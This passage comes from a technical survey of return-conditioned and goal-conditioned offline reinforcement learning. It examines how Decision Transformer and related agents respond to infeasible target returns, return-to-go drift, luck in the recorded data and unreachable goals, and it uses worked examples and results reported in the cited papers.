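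A different part of the network could also explain the results. Chen and colleagues turn each return into a list of numbers and then apply *layer normalisation*, which shifts and rescales the list so that its average is 0 and its spread is 1. Take a return of R and a token that starts as the list (R, 1, −R − 1):

| Return R | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −2) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) |
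| 10 | (10, 1, −11) | (1.16, 0.12, −1.28) |
| 100 | (100, 1, −101) | (1.22, 0.01, −1.23) |

Going from 10 to 100 hardly changes the result. If the token contains only the return, an extremely high target therefore looks much like a high one, and the separate state token is unaffected. This would produce a plateau even if attention gave weight to every token.

Now suppose the middle number in a joint token carries information about the state. After normalisation, it is 0.71 at a return of 1 but 0.01 at a return of 100, so the extreme target leaves the robot walking with almost no information about its state. This would make DT-Concat collapse if it keeps the normalisation step.

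How much this matters in practice depends on the learned weights and the scale of the returns, which the toy numbers don't capture. But it predicts the same two curves as the attention hypothesis, so DT-Concat can't be used to distinguish between them. A more direct test would be to record how attention to the return changes as the target return moves beyond the training data.

Joining the command to the state doesn't force a network to use the command. Srivastava and colleagues had this problem with plain networks that received the two together. They explain that such a network can easily give the command very low weights and still reduce its loss, especially early in training, when the data are less diverse. Whether a network uses the command depends on how much the command helps it predict the recorded actions.

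### How closely the agents follow commands within the data

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer on medium-replay data for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and recorded how its first attention layer weighted the tokens. The layer put most of its attention on states and very little on returns. The agent also achieved a return far above the commanded one at every target they plotted.

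This fits the idea that Decision Transformer makes little use of returns in general. But attention weight is only a partial measure of influence, because a token with a small weight can still have a large effect if its value vector is large.

The same paper measures the gap between target and achieved return on twelve locomotion datasets. For each dataset, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced targets from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns, and rescaled them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 100. Every target is within the range of the data, so the results show how closely achieved returns match the targets in that range, but not whether agents can extrapolate beyond it.

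They compared several designs, including *Decision ConvFormer*, which replaces attention with convolution (a fixed pattern of weights over neighbouring tokens), and their own *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, or RADT. Averaged over Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the gaps are:

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
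| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 26.3 | 20.0 |

An agent that ignored the command and always earned exactly 50 would miss the seven targets by 50, 33.3, 16.7, 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, an average of 28.6. On the medium datasets, Decision Transformer's average miss was no smaller. It may still have been responding to the command, since variation between episodes also adds to the miss, but a user would have gained little from setting the target.

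The medium datasets are difficult because they contain data from one policy whose returns differ largely by chance, so commanding a high return doesn't indicate which actions the network should take. The rescaling also magnifies small differences in these datasets, because the range from 0 to 100 may cover only a narrow band of actual returns.

Decision ConvFormer's gaps are nearly as large as Decision Transformer's even though it has no attention layers, so attention is at most part of the reason these models follow commands loosely. Any architecture can learn to rely on recent states and actions if they predict the next action well. For example, someone who sees a robot walking briskly for twenty steps can guess its next movement without knowing the return.

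RADT separates the returns from the states and actions and adds two ways for the returns to affect the output:

- One attention layer looks only at returns. Its weights must add up to 1, so states can't take any share of them.
- At each time step, small networks read the return and compute numbers that multiply and shift the state and action tokens.

On medium-replay data, RADT reduced the gap for Ant from Decision Transformer's 23.2 to 3.5, or 15% of its original size. Multiplying and shifting contributed more to this than the return-only attention layer did. The first change alone reduced the gap to 19% of Decision Transformer's, and the second alone reduced it to 42%. But RADT barely helped on HalfCheetah medium data, where its gap was 36.3 and Decision Transformer's was 36.9.

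The Atari results are also a reason for some caution about the 2021 curves. Decision Transformer missed its targets by an average of 20.4 on Pong, where Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match. Part of the difference may come from variation between episodes, which a plot of averages doesn't show. On Seaquest its average gap was 42.5, larger than if it had always earned 50, and RADT reduced the gap to 21.0. If Decision Transformer follows commands this loosely within the Seaquest data, it is hard to attribute its returns beyond that data to the command.

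The gap on Qbert averaged 184.1, although it varied greatly between training runs. A gap that large on a scale from 0 to 100 almost certainly means the agent earned far more than the user asked for. That is fine if the user wants a high score, but Tanaka and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as a game opponent that a beginner can beat.

RADT clearly changes the curve within the data, but we can't tell from the sweep what happens above the top 5%. RADT might collapse beyond the data as DT-Concat did, since both tie actions more closely to the return. In a separate comparison of the highest returns each method could earn, RADT outscored Decision Transformer on all nine datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, so following the commanded return more closely doesn't have to reduce performance.

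### What a plateau costs

For a robot's operator, a plateau is better than a collapse, because a robot commanded to walk impossibly fast keeps walking at the speed it learned instead of falling over. But if the plateau occurs because the network barely uses the command, the robot will also keep walking at that speed when the operator tells it to slow down.

Srivastava and colleagues cared more about this second problem and concluded that the network must be built so that, in any state, "the appropriate action to take depends strongly on the command input". Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, praise Decision Transformer because its attention layers can ignore a bad command. Srivastava and colleagues want the agent to earn whatever return the user names, high or low, while Nguyen and colleagues mainly want a high return when the user can't choose the target well.

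These aims are compatible in principle, because the plateau in the first table of this section follows every command up to 60 and levels off only after that. It requires a network that responds strongly to commands in the data and weakly to those beyond them. One of Srivastava and colleagues' designs has a built-in tendency in this direction. It multiplies the signals from the observation o by a *gate* that depends on the command c:

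y = f(V·o + q) × σ(U·c + p)

U, V, p and q are learned, f is a standard activation function, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary command can set the gates anywhere in that range. As the command becomes more extreme, each gate that depends on it approaches either 0 or 1, so doubling an already extreme target has little further effect on this layer.

The other design, called bilinear, uses the command to compute the weights it applies to the observation. These weights grow without limit as the command increases, so the two designs should extrapolate differently. The gated network could still settle on a useless action, because its formula limits how much the output can change but doesn't ensure that the action is good.

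At a good plateau, the agent performs roughly as well as the best behaviour in the data. Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with networks that imitate the 10% of the data with the highest returns. Over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and imitation averaged 56.7. On Atari, where they had much less data, Decision Transformer did far better, scoring 267.5 on Breakout against 28.5 for imitation. They suggest that when data are scarce, the model benefits from training on all trajectories, including those with returns far from the target.

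### Choosing the target

The achieved return can also miss the target when the target is below the highest return in the data. When Emmons and colleagues varied the target for RvS on medium-expert data for Walker2d, the robot performed at the level of either the weaker policy or the expert, never in between. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105.

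Emmons and colleagues conclude that the network can't interpolate between the two policies and in effect imitates one or the other. A target in the gap has few similar trajectories in the data, even though some recorded returns are higher, so comparing the target with the dataset's maximum return would not reveal the problem.

It also makes scores hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues ran RvS on the same dataset with the expert's return, nominally 100, as the target and got 102.2 instead of 70. If the two groups defined the expert's return slightly differently, their targets could have fallen on opposite sides of the jump. Differences in training could also have moved the jump.

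When Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return, 110 worked best for the medium-expert datasets, 90 for Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay, and 40 for HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay. RvS scored 38.0 on HalfCheetah medium-replay with the target of 40, but −0.4 when Nguyen and colleagues commanded the expert's return.

However, a lower target isn't always safer. On Hopper medium-replay, RvS scored 73.5 with the tuned target of 90, but 87.7 in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, which used the expert's return as the target. Their training settings also differed, so the higher target may not have caused the higher score, but the result is still evidence against always choosing a lower target.

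Nguyen and colleagues tested four target returns on the three Walker2d datasets: 0.8 and 1.0 times the highest return in the data, and 1.0 and 2.0 times the expert's return. RvS did best at 0.8 times the data's maximum on the medium dataset and at 1.0 times on the other two, so a target above the data's maximum was not the best choice on any of them.

Emmons and colleagues did not resolve how to choose a target without trial runs. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, discussed earlier, uses state-by-state estimates to set the target, so the user does not have to choose it.

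## Targets that look attainable and are not

Capping the target at the best return in the data avoids the most obvious off-support commands, but the target may still be infeasible. The best recorded return may have come from luck that no policy can reliably repeat. The cap also applies only to the first command of an episode, and the program changes the command after every reward.

### Commanding a lucky return

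Brandfonbrener and colleagues built three one-step examples in which even the ideal policy, with unlimited data, falls short of the commanded return. Each example involves a small probability ε of an unusual outcome. With ε at 1% and a command of 1, they work out like this:

| Available actions | Recorded behaviour | Response to a command of 1 | Average return | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
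| A lottery that pays 1 with probability 1% | Always the lottery | Always the lottery | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A sure payment of 0.99, or the same lottery | Each half the time | Always the lottery | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| A good action that pays 1 with probability 99%, or the same lottery | Good action 1% of the time | Each half the time | 0.50 | 0.99 |

If the lottery is the only action, the command is infeasible but harmless, because the agent has no better action to take. The data still contain the commanded return, since 10,000 recorded episodes would include about 100 wins.

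When a sure payment of 0.99 is also available, commanding a return of 1 lowers the agent's average return. Every recorded return of 1 came from the lottery, so by Bayes' rule the agent always chooses the lottery. It averages 0.01, whereas an agent that ignored the command and copied the recorded behaviour would average 0.50. The user could fix this by commanding 0.99 instead, which selects the sure payment every time.

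In the example with the good action, no command makes the agent choose that action reliably. The agent takes the good action in 100 of the 10,000 episodes and earns 1 in 99 of them. It plays the lottery in the other 9,900 and earns 1 in 1% of them, which is also 99. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so when commanded to earn 1, the policy chooses each action half the time. The only other return in the data is 0, and commanding 0 makes the agent play the lottery almost every time.

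The command of 1 is feasible in this example, since the good action fulfils it 99% of the time. But hindsight relabelling gives both kinds of win equal weight. Using the command is still far better than copying the recorded behaviour, which would average only 0.02.

Returns of 1 are rare in all three examples, and the guarantee in Theorem 1 is too weak to be useful when the target return is rare. However, counting how many episodes reach the target doesn't always reveal whether luck was involved. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task with three actions. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the third is a worse gamble that never returns exactly 1. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time, so half of all episodes return 1.

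A third of the episodes that returned 1 used the second action, a gamble with an average return of −2.5. When commanded to return 1, the ideal policy therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17. This average is negative even though the target is common in the data and the other action achieves it every time.

### What a command must not reveal

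Paster and colleagues attribute the failure to conditioning on success, which removes every episode in which the gamble lost. A policy trained to imitate the remaining episodes, which all returned 1, acts as if gambling were safe. More data doesn't help, because the gamble also won in every new episode that returned 1.

They also prove when this problem disappears. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a policy that remembers the whole episode so far, and an outcome that sometimes occurs in the data. The policy then achieves the commanded outcome consistently if and only if the outcome carries no information about the environment's chance events. More precisely, learning the outcome must not help someone who already knows the starting state and the actions so far predict the next state.

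In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble won. The agent's choice of the second action passes, because knowing it leaves the result of the gamble as uncertain as before. The average return of all episodes in which the agent chose that action also passes, and unlike the action itself, it is something a user would want to command.

### Relabelling with average returns

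Their method, *ESPER*, turns this into a training procedure. It sorts trajectories into groups that reflect the agent's behaviour rather than its luck, then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its group. The name stands for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, and the training has three phases:

1. A neural network reads each trajectory and assigns it a group label I. A second network tries to predict the next state from the history and the label, while the first learns to choose labels that don't help with this prediction.
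2. Another network learns the average return for each label.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on the same trajectories, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

The sorting network could satisfy the first phase by giving every trajectory the same label, which would be useless. To prevent this, the label must also help predict the agent's actions. The loss for the sorting network combines the two requirements:

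L = − β₁ log p(aₜ | sₜ, I) + β₂ log q(sₜ₊₁ | history, I)

The first term is small when the label helps predict the action a. The second is small when the other network's prediction q assigns low probability to the state that followed. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the balance between them.

In the example with the good action, a perfect sorting would put the 100 episodes with that action in one group, labeled 0.99, and the 9,900 lottery episodes in another, labeled 0.01. A lottery win would then be treated as an example of how to earn 0.01, so a command of 0.99 would select the good action every time.

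The relabelling also makes the user's simple check more informative. If the lottery is the only action, the highest label is 0.01, so a command of 1 is outside the range of the relabelled data. The command was infeasible before relabelling too, but it was within the range of the original returns.

A return label that is an average doesn't guarantee what any single episode will earn. A label of 0.8 may describe behaviour that earns 1 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Someone who needs at least 0.5 in 90% of episodes would still be choosing an infeasible target, because this behaviour reaches 0.5 in only 80%.

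### Results on three games of chance

Paster and colleagues made their own benchmarks because the usual locomotion and Atari tasks are nearly deterministic and hide the problem. Besides the gambling task, they used two games:

- In *Connect Four*, the agent earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the opponent has a 20% chance of neglecting the rightmost column. The million steps of data mix reasonable play with a policy that always drops its pieces in that column, a strategy that depends on the opponent's mistake.
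- In a simplified version of the number puzzle *2048*, the agent earns 1 if it creates a tile worth 128 and otherwise nothing. The five million steps come from a random player and an expert.

The experiments compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and *Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL), which estimates the value of each action and keeps those estimates low for actions with little data. The scores are averages over three training runs, using the best target for each method that takes one. A perfect policy would average 1 on every task.

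| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives conflicting results for the return-conditioned agent in Connect Four. Its text puts the agent's average at no more than 0.2, a win rate of about 60%, while its table lists 0.80. ESPER scores higher than either figure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

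On 2048, Decision Transformer performed about the same with 5% of the data as with all of it, whereas ESPER's achieved return moved closer to the target as the data grew. Decision Transformer's result matches the theory, since extra episodes can't correct a misleading label. ESPER's win rate also varied with the command, from 30% to 80%.

Another experiment tested whether removing luck from the labels accounted for ESPER's results. The researchers trained several versions of ESPER on the gambling task with different settings and measured how much each version's labels revealed about the next state. Versions whose labels revealed more earned less reward.

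ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its first phase trains two networks against each other, which can make training sensitive to settings. The same data can also be grouped in many ways, so results can vary between runs. The researchers tested it only with returns as commands, and they note that an average may make little sense when the command is an image of a goal.

### When luck does little damage

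Rawat warns that when outcomes depend partly on chance, return-conditioned agents may favour actions with a high best-case return over actions with a high average return. The damage should be small when the same actions do well by both measures, or when the target is close to what good behaviour earns in an ordinary episode.

In a simulation from the same survey, a retailer has 30 units of perishable stock and sets a price in each of 20 periods, while demand varies at random. The best policy averages a return of 192, and Rawat set the target to about 184. RvS earned 97.0% of the best policy's average, Decision Transformer earned 96.3%, and plain imitation earned 96.8%. The recorded prices were already close to optimal, so the test was easy and conditioning on the return made almost no difference.

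When random prices made up 90% of the behaviour policy, RvS and Decision Transformer fell to 86% of the best average, while plain imitation stayed at 95% or above. Rawat attributes the drop to weaker support for the target in the data. Luck may also have contributed, because a retailer who sets prices mostly at random probably needs unusually high demand to reach 184. The imitation policy could learn the most common price for each situation without having to single out those lucky episodes.

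### A shortfall raises the remaining target

A target can also be feasible at the start of an episode and become infeasible a few steps later. This happens because Decision Transformer subtracts each reward from the target, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its closed-loop control mechanism. The subtraction lets the agent respond to what has happened so far, and an agent that is slightly behind may be able to catch up. But if the agent keeps earning too little, the remaining target eventually exceeds what any policy could earn in the rest of the episode.

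Suppose the target is 100 over 10 steps, and the agent earns 5 per step instead of the required 10. RvS takes the average reward per remaining step as its command, which is the last column here:

| Steps taken | Return so far | Return-to-go | Steps left | Average command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 85 | 7 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| 9 | 45 | 55 | 1 | 55 |

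If the maximum reward is 12 per step, the original target of 100 was feasible, since perfect play over all ten steps would earn 120. After three steps, the agent still needs 85, but perfect play could add only 84. The agent can no longer reach the target, even though its only mistake was walking at half speed for those three steps.

The average command after t steps is 5 + 50 / (10 − t). The agent is heading for a shortfall of 50, which the program spreads over fewer steps as the episode goes on. In longer episodes, the commands near the end are more extreme. With a target of 10,000 over 1,000 steps and the same reward of 5 per step, the average command is 15 at the halfway point, 55 after 900 steps and 5,005 before the last step.

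The last command of 55 looks ordinary as a total, but it is impossible to achieve with one step left. A network that doesn't receive the time step as input lacks the information to detect this. Decision Transformer does receive the time step, but its training data has no examples that combine a return-to-go of 55 with the last step.

### Penalties and the cap on LunarLander

Penalties can push the running target return above its starting value, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it on LunarLander at an estimate of the highest possible return. LunarLander was the only common benchmark on which they saw the problem.

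The cap rules out targets that are too high for any episode, but not those that are too high for the time left. In the ten-step example, the highest possible return is 120 and the return-to-go never rises above 100, so a cap at 120 would never take effect. A useful limit would have to shrink as the episode went on, from 84 with seven steps left to 12 with one left. In a realistic environment, it would also have to depend on the state, since a spacecraft about to crash can't earn as much as one descending steadily.

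Upside-down reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with its other input, the number of steps remaining. If an episode ran longer than the user specified, this number would fall to zero and then below it. Srivastava and colleagues kept it at 1 or above during evaluation. The input stays valid, but once it reaches 1, the command at every step is to collect all of the remaining return in a single step.

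### Drift below zero

The return-to-go can also drift in the opposite direction. Tanaka and colleagues plotted it over whole episodes for the Ant agent from the previous section, which earned far more than the commanded return at every target. Its return-to-go fell well below zero instead of ending there.

A negative return-to-go is a command to lose points. In this experiment, it didn't stop the agent from earning more, which is further evidence that this model made little use of the return. The result also shows that drift doesn't always hurt performance, at least when the agent overshoots and the user is happy with a higher score.

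### Drift in a traffic-control system

In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) trained a Decision Transformer to control simulated traffic lights so that an emergency vehicle could get through quickly. The higher the target return, the more the controller favours the emergency vehicle over other traffic. On a grid of 16 intersections, they found that the return-to-go drifted outside the training range in fewer than 2% of episodes at extreme targets. They warn that drift may be more common on larger or irregular road networks.

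In the bad episodes, the traffic lights oscillated between phases without helping the emergency vehicle or anyone else. This happened in about 2% of episodes with a target of 100 and 8% with a target of 150, and the researchers attribute it to return-to-go drift. If they ran 100 episodes per target, as in their main sweep, these rates amount to about two and eight episodes.

The low rate of drift is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Recorded episodes had returns between −1,500 and −200, and the return-to-go at individual steps ranged from −1,500 to 100. An agent that has a target of 100 and earns −200 ends with a return-to-go of 300, far above that range. Either the agent earned hundreds of points more than any recorded episode, or the researchers used a looser definition of drift.

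The same numbers make the cause of the failures uncertain. Targets of 100 and 150 are well above the best recorded return of −200, so these agents' commands were outside the training data even before any drift. Yet most such episodes seem to have gone well. The average travel time fell from 138.2 seconds at a target of −400 to 88.6 at 0 and 72.4 at 100, while the fastest 1% of expert episodes in the data averaged 94.2.

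That would be impressive extrapolation, but the travel times also need checking. Su and colleagues calculate that a route of average length takes at least 120 seconds without delays, which can't be right if the average trip took 88.6 seconds.

### Does drift feed itself?

If an unreachable command makes the agent act worse, drift could reinforce itself. The agent would collect less reward, the shortfall would raise the command, and the higher command would make the next action worse. Whether this happens depends on how the agent responds to commands beyond its training data.

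In the one-state machine from earlier, a push of force g/10 earns g, and the data cover returns up to 10. Suppose the agent pushes ten times with a total target of 100, and each command is the average reward still needed per push. If the first push slips and earns 1 instead of 10, the second command is 99/9 = 11, slightly above the highest return in the data.

- If the agent's force keeps rising with the command, and harder pushes keep earning more, it earns 11 on each remaining push and reaches exactly 100.
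- If its force levels off at the highest recorded value, it earns 10 on each remaining push and finishes with 91.
- If its force falls as the command rises above 10, reaching zero at a command of 20, one slip costs it half of the return:

| Push | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 10 | 11 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 13 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 25 | 50 |
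| Reward | 1 | 9 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 50. The decline is barely noticeable for several pushes and then very fast, because fewer steps remain to make up each new shortfall. Without the slip, all three agents would have earned 100.

Luck can start the same process even for the ideal policy. Suppose a safe action normally gives a reward of 1 per step, a lottery gives 2 with a probability of 1%, and an agent has a sensible target of 2 over two steps. It chooses the safe action but gets nothing because of a rare fault. Subtracting that zero reward from the target leaves a command of 2 in one step. Only lottery wins match that command in the data, so the agent plays the lottery and gives up an almost certain 1 for an average of 0.02.

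Drift can worsen an agent's actions in principle, but the experiments on trained agents don't show how often it does. The response curves from the previous section show that RvS and DT-Concat can collapse when the initial target is too high. A target that becomes too high during the episode would plausibly have the same effect, but the curves don't separate the effects of the two. Su and colleagues attribute the incoherent traffic signals to drift but didn't test it separately from the extreme starting targets.

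To test whether drift in the return-to-go lowers an agent's return, an experimenter could set a feasible target and run each episode twice from the same state. In the first run, the program would subtract each reward from the return-to-go as usual. In the second, it would also replace any return-to-go outside the range recorded for that point in an episode with the nearest value inside the range. If the second run consistently earned more, drift would be responsible for the difference. The two runs should earn about the same for an agent like the Decision Transformer on Walker2d, whose return stayed level at high targets.

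## Goals that the agent cannot reach

If the highest attainable return is known, a program can replace any higher target with it. An unreachable state has no such obvious replacement. If a user sends a robot to a room behind a locked door, the corridor outside and the room next door are both possible substitutes, but neither is a smaller amount of what the user requested, as a lower return would be.

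Goal-conditioned training often gives no credit for coming close. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of 1 if the agent gets within a fixed distance of the goal and 0 otherwise, so a robot that stops just outside that distance earns as little as one that never moved. Goals are easier than returns in one respect, though. The policy receives the same goal at every step, so the command can't drift the way a return-to-go does as rewards are subtracted from it.

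An agent can also receive a goal and a target return together. Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated robot arm a goal position for a cube and a target return of 0. In one version of the task, each step without success reduced the return by 1, so a return of 0 was impossible unless the cube started almost at its goal. The average return was −8.26, yet the arm pushed the cube into place in 95.0% of episodes. The impossible target return did little harm, presumably because the goal already specified where the cube should go.

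### Impossible, cut off, unseen or uncontrollable

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies unreachable goals in a small grid game. The agent has to avoid lava squares and find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. Once it picks up an item, it can't put it down.

Some goals are *impossible* because they match no state of the environment, such as a picture of this game's board with no agent on it. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person being in London and Paris at the same time. For a robot that is given photographs as goals, a picture of somebody else's table would have much the same effect.

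Other goals are *unreachable from the present state*. After the agent picks up the sword, it can't return to any state in which it has no sword. An agent that hasn't picked up the sword may reach those states easily, so a fixed list of forbidden goals can't solve the problem. The remaining time also matters, since an agent with 20 steps left can't reach a state 30 steps away.

A goal may also be reachable but never seen in training. The difficulty then depends on what the data contain. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard, an agent may reach a white square by interpolating. It sets a harder test by placing the training goals near the centre of the map and the test goals near the edge. Jung and colleagues distinguish such unseen goals from stitching problems, where the data contain both the state and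 the goal but never together. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) tests stitching problems in which an agent can reach the goal only by combining the behaviour of several recorded policies.

Finally, a goal can be *outside the agent's control*. Bagaria and colleagues give the example of sunny weather. The sun sometimes comes out, so hindsight relabelling treats some trajectories as examples of how to make it shine. If sunshine is equally likely after every action, the ideal policy just copies the recorded behaviour.

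A goal can count as feasible even if the agent has no influence over it. If 95% of days are sunny, a command to make it sunny succeeds 95% of the time whatever the agent does. Bagaria and colleagues look for such goals by comparing how often a goal occurs when an agent seeks it with how often it occurs when an agent avoids it.

### Why relabelling leaves the gap open

Consider what happens to a failed attempt under the supervised training described at the start:

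1. The user commands a robot to enter the locked room. The robot walks down the corridor, pushes at the door and is still beside it when the episode ends.
2. Relabelling replaces the goal "locked room" with "the spot beside the door", because that is where the robot ended up.
3. Training treats the robot's actions as the correct way to reach the new goal.
4. The relabelled data contain no record that anyone asked for the locked room, so the command is as unfamiliar the next time as it was the first.

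Step 2 is legitimate because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains, the commanded goal does not affect how the environment responds to actions, so a recording remains accurate when the goal changes. But the new goal always comes from a state that the agent reached, so more data add only reachable goals.

Relabelling leaves out many reachable goals as well as unreachable ones, so a goal's absence from training does not show that the agent cannot reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two such omissions. If relabelling uses only later states in the same trajectory, the agent never learns about returning to earlier ones. If the recorded episodes are short, it never learns about distant goals. An accessible room at the far end of a building may therefore be missing from training, just as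 a locked room would be.

Some methods retain information about failures. When an agent collects its own data, training can keep the original goals alongside the relabelled ones. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tracks the original goal and adds negative feedback to goal-conditioned supervised learning. However, a failed attempt doesn't prove that a goal is impossible, since a better policy might have succeeded.

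### High values for impossible goals

Training doesn't determine a supervised policy's action for a goal it cannot reach, just as it doesn't for a return beyond the data, but the network outputs an action anyway. That output doesn't show whether the policy has learned to reach the goal.

Many goal-conditioned agents also learn a *value function*, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the probability of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s. An unreachable goal should have a value of zero, but a value function trained only on relabelled successes has no examples with that value.

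If a recording goes from the corridor to the kitchen in three steps and is relabelled with the kitchen as the goal, the last step has a training target of 1. Without discounting, each earlier step's target is the estimated value of the next state. A function that outputs 1 for every state, action and goal matches all three targets, as well as those from every other successful recording, but it also gives the locked room a value of 1.

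Other researchers give a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, interpret the resulting value as the negative of the expected number of steps. With relabelled episodes of 50 steps, the observed distances give values between −50 and 0. Without discounting, the locked room should have a value of minus infinity, but the network has no training examples with values like that.

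These errors are especially harmful when a planner chooses its own intermediate goals, because it picks those with the highest estimated values, which may be overestimates. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that already has the sword and shield but plans to reach the monster through a state in which it has neither. They also describe the opposite error, in which an agent wrongly rejects a reachable state and chooses a riskier alternative.

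An obvious remedy is to pair states with random goals from elsewhere in the dataset and label these pairs as failures, but some labels will be wrong because the agent could have reached the goal by a route that no single recording shows. Using random goals without the failure labels avoids this error and can help with stitching, but Yang and Pajarinen warn that it creates many unreachable pairs, which can make the policy worse. Their method estimates which goals are reachable and uses those more often.

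### A robot trained on its successes

In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) tested on real robots how much the missing failures matter. Their data contained over 800,000 episodes from seven robot arms, equivalent to more than six months of continuous operation. The policies that produced the data were learning 12 ordinary tasks, such as grasping food, and did not take goals as input. In the new system, a goal was a camera image of the desired arrangement.

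Chebotar and colleagues found that value learning with relabelled successes alone achieved 0% success on all the real-robot skills they tested, which they attribute to the lack of negative examples. In simulation, adding random goals as failures was enough for only the easiest of four tasks, and plain imitation did better even on that one. A random goal image might show a different scene, so telling it apart from the correct goal teaches the network little about which actions work.

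Their own method instead creates examples of failure by choosing different actions. For a given state and goal, it picks actions that don't appear in the data but to which the network currently assigns high values, and trains those values toward zero. This assumes that any departure from the recorded actions misses the goal unless another recording shows a recovery.

The method also connects recordings. If one recording ends with an object grasped and another starts from that point and ends with the object on a plate, the value of the second can pass back to the first. With this addition, the robots succeeded in 66% of trials that involved placing an object in a container, compared with 8% without it.

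In principle, the method should also lower the values of goals to which no chain of recordings leads. Because it lowers them for lack of evidence, it treats a reachable goal that the data never connect to the current state the same as an impossible one. The experiments don't test impossible goals. For each trial, the researchers arranged the objects, photographed them and then moved them back to random starting positions, so the arrangement was always physically possible.

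### Success rates on unseen goals

Yang and colleagues tested goals outside the training data, first with a point moving on a plane. The training trajectories and goals were mainly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. The right policy everywhere is to move toward the goal, by at most 1 per step in each dimension.

The paths differed by method:

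- Behavioural cloning generalised well when the data came from an expert, but copied the noise in worse data.
- A value-based method with relabelling and no protection against overestimated actions avoided the recorded actions and took odd paths.
- Conservative Q-Learning, with its deliberately low estimates for rare actions, stayed in the upper half when trained on clean expert data.

The third result shows that pessimism, which keeps an agent from relying on falsely predicted successes, can also keep it from reaching goals that only require applying a familiar rule in a new place.

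The researchers then built a benchmark with simulated robot arms and hands. Nine tasks had starts and goals like those in the training data, and 17 did not. They tested each agent on 200 random goals per task and averaged the results over five training runs:

| Method | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| Supervised learning with relabelling | 62.3% | 28.8% |
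| Conservative Q-Learning with relabelling | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |

*GOAT*, Yang and colleagues' own method, still imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated value than usual for reaching the goal. Adding this weighting to supervised learning with relabelling raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 28.8% to 53.1%. GOAT also discards the worst actions and emphasises state-goal pairs for which the estimates of several value networks diverge.

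Calling all 17 tasks tests of unseen goals is slightly misleading. In one group, every training episode had the arm push a cube from one place to another on the right side of a table. The tests then changed the starting side, the goal side or both. Supervised learning with relabelling gave these success rates:

| Cube starts on | Goal on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 82.1% |
| Right | Left | 40.1% |
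| Left | Right | 38.8% |
| Left | Left | 35.4% |

Reaching a familiar goal from an unfamiliar start was about as hard as reaching an unfamiliar goal from a familiar start. We would expect this if the combination of state and goal determines whether a command has support in the training data.

Comparing left with right is also fairer than comparing near with far. When the task was to slide an object to a target, GOAT's success rate fell from 76.9% for near goals to 29.0% for far ones, and supervised learning's fell from 28.0% to zero. Far targets may be harder to hit even for an agent trained on them, so the lack of training data may not explain the whole drop.

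The network's structure can provide some of the required generalisation. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricted training goals to one quadrant of the workspace and tested on all four. Both methods it compared did worse than when trained on goals from the whole workspace, but the one with built-in rotational symmetry did better than the other on the unseen goals. Jung and colleagues' policy describes a new goal by its difference from a familiar one. It succeeded 1.36 times as often as the best rival method designed for extrapolation, and did about as well as the standard policy on familiar goals.

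### New goals for planners

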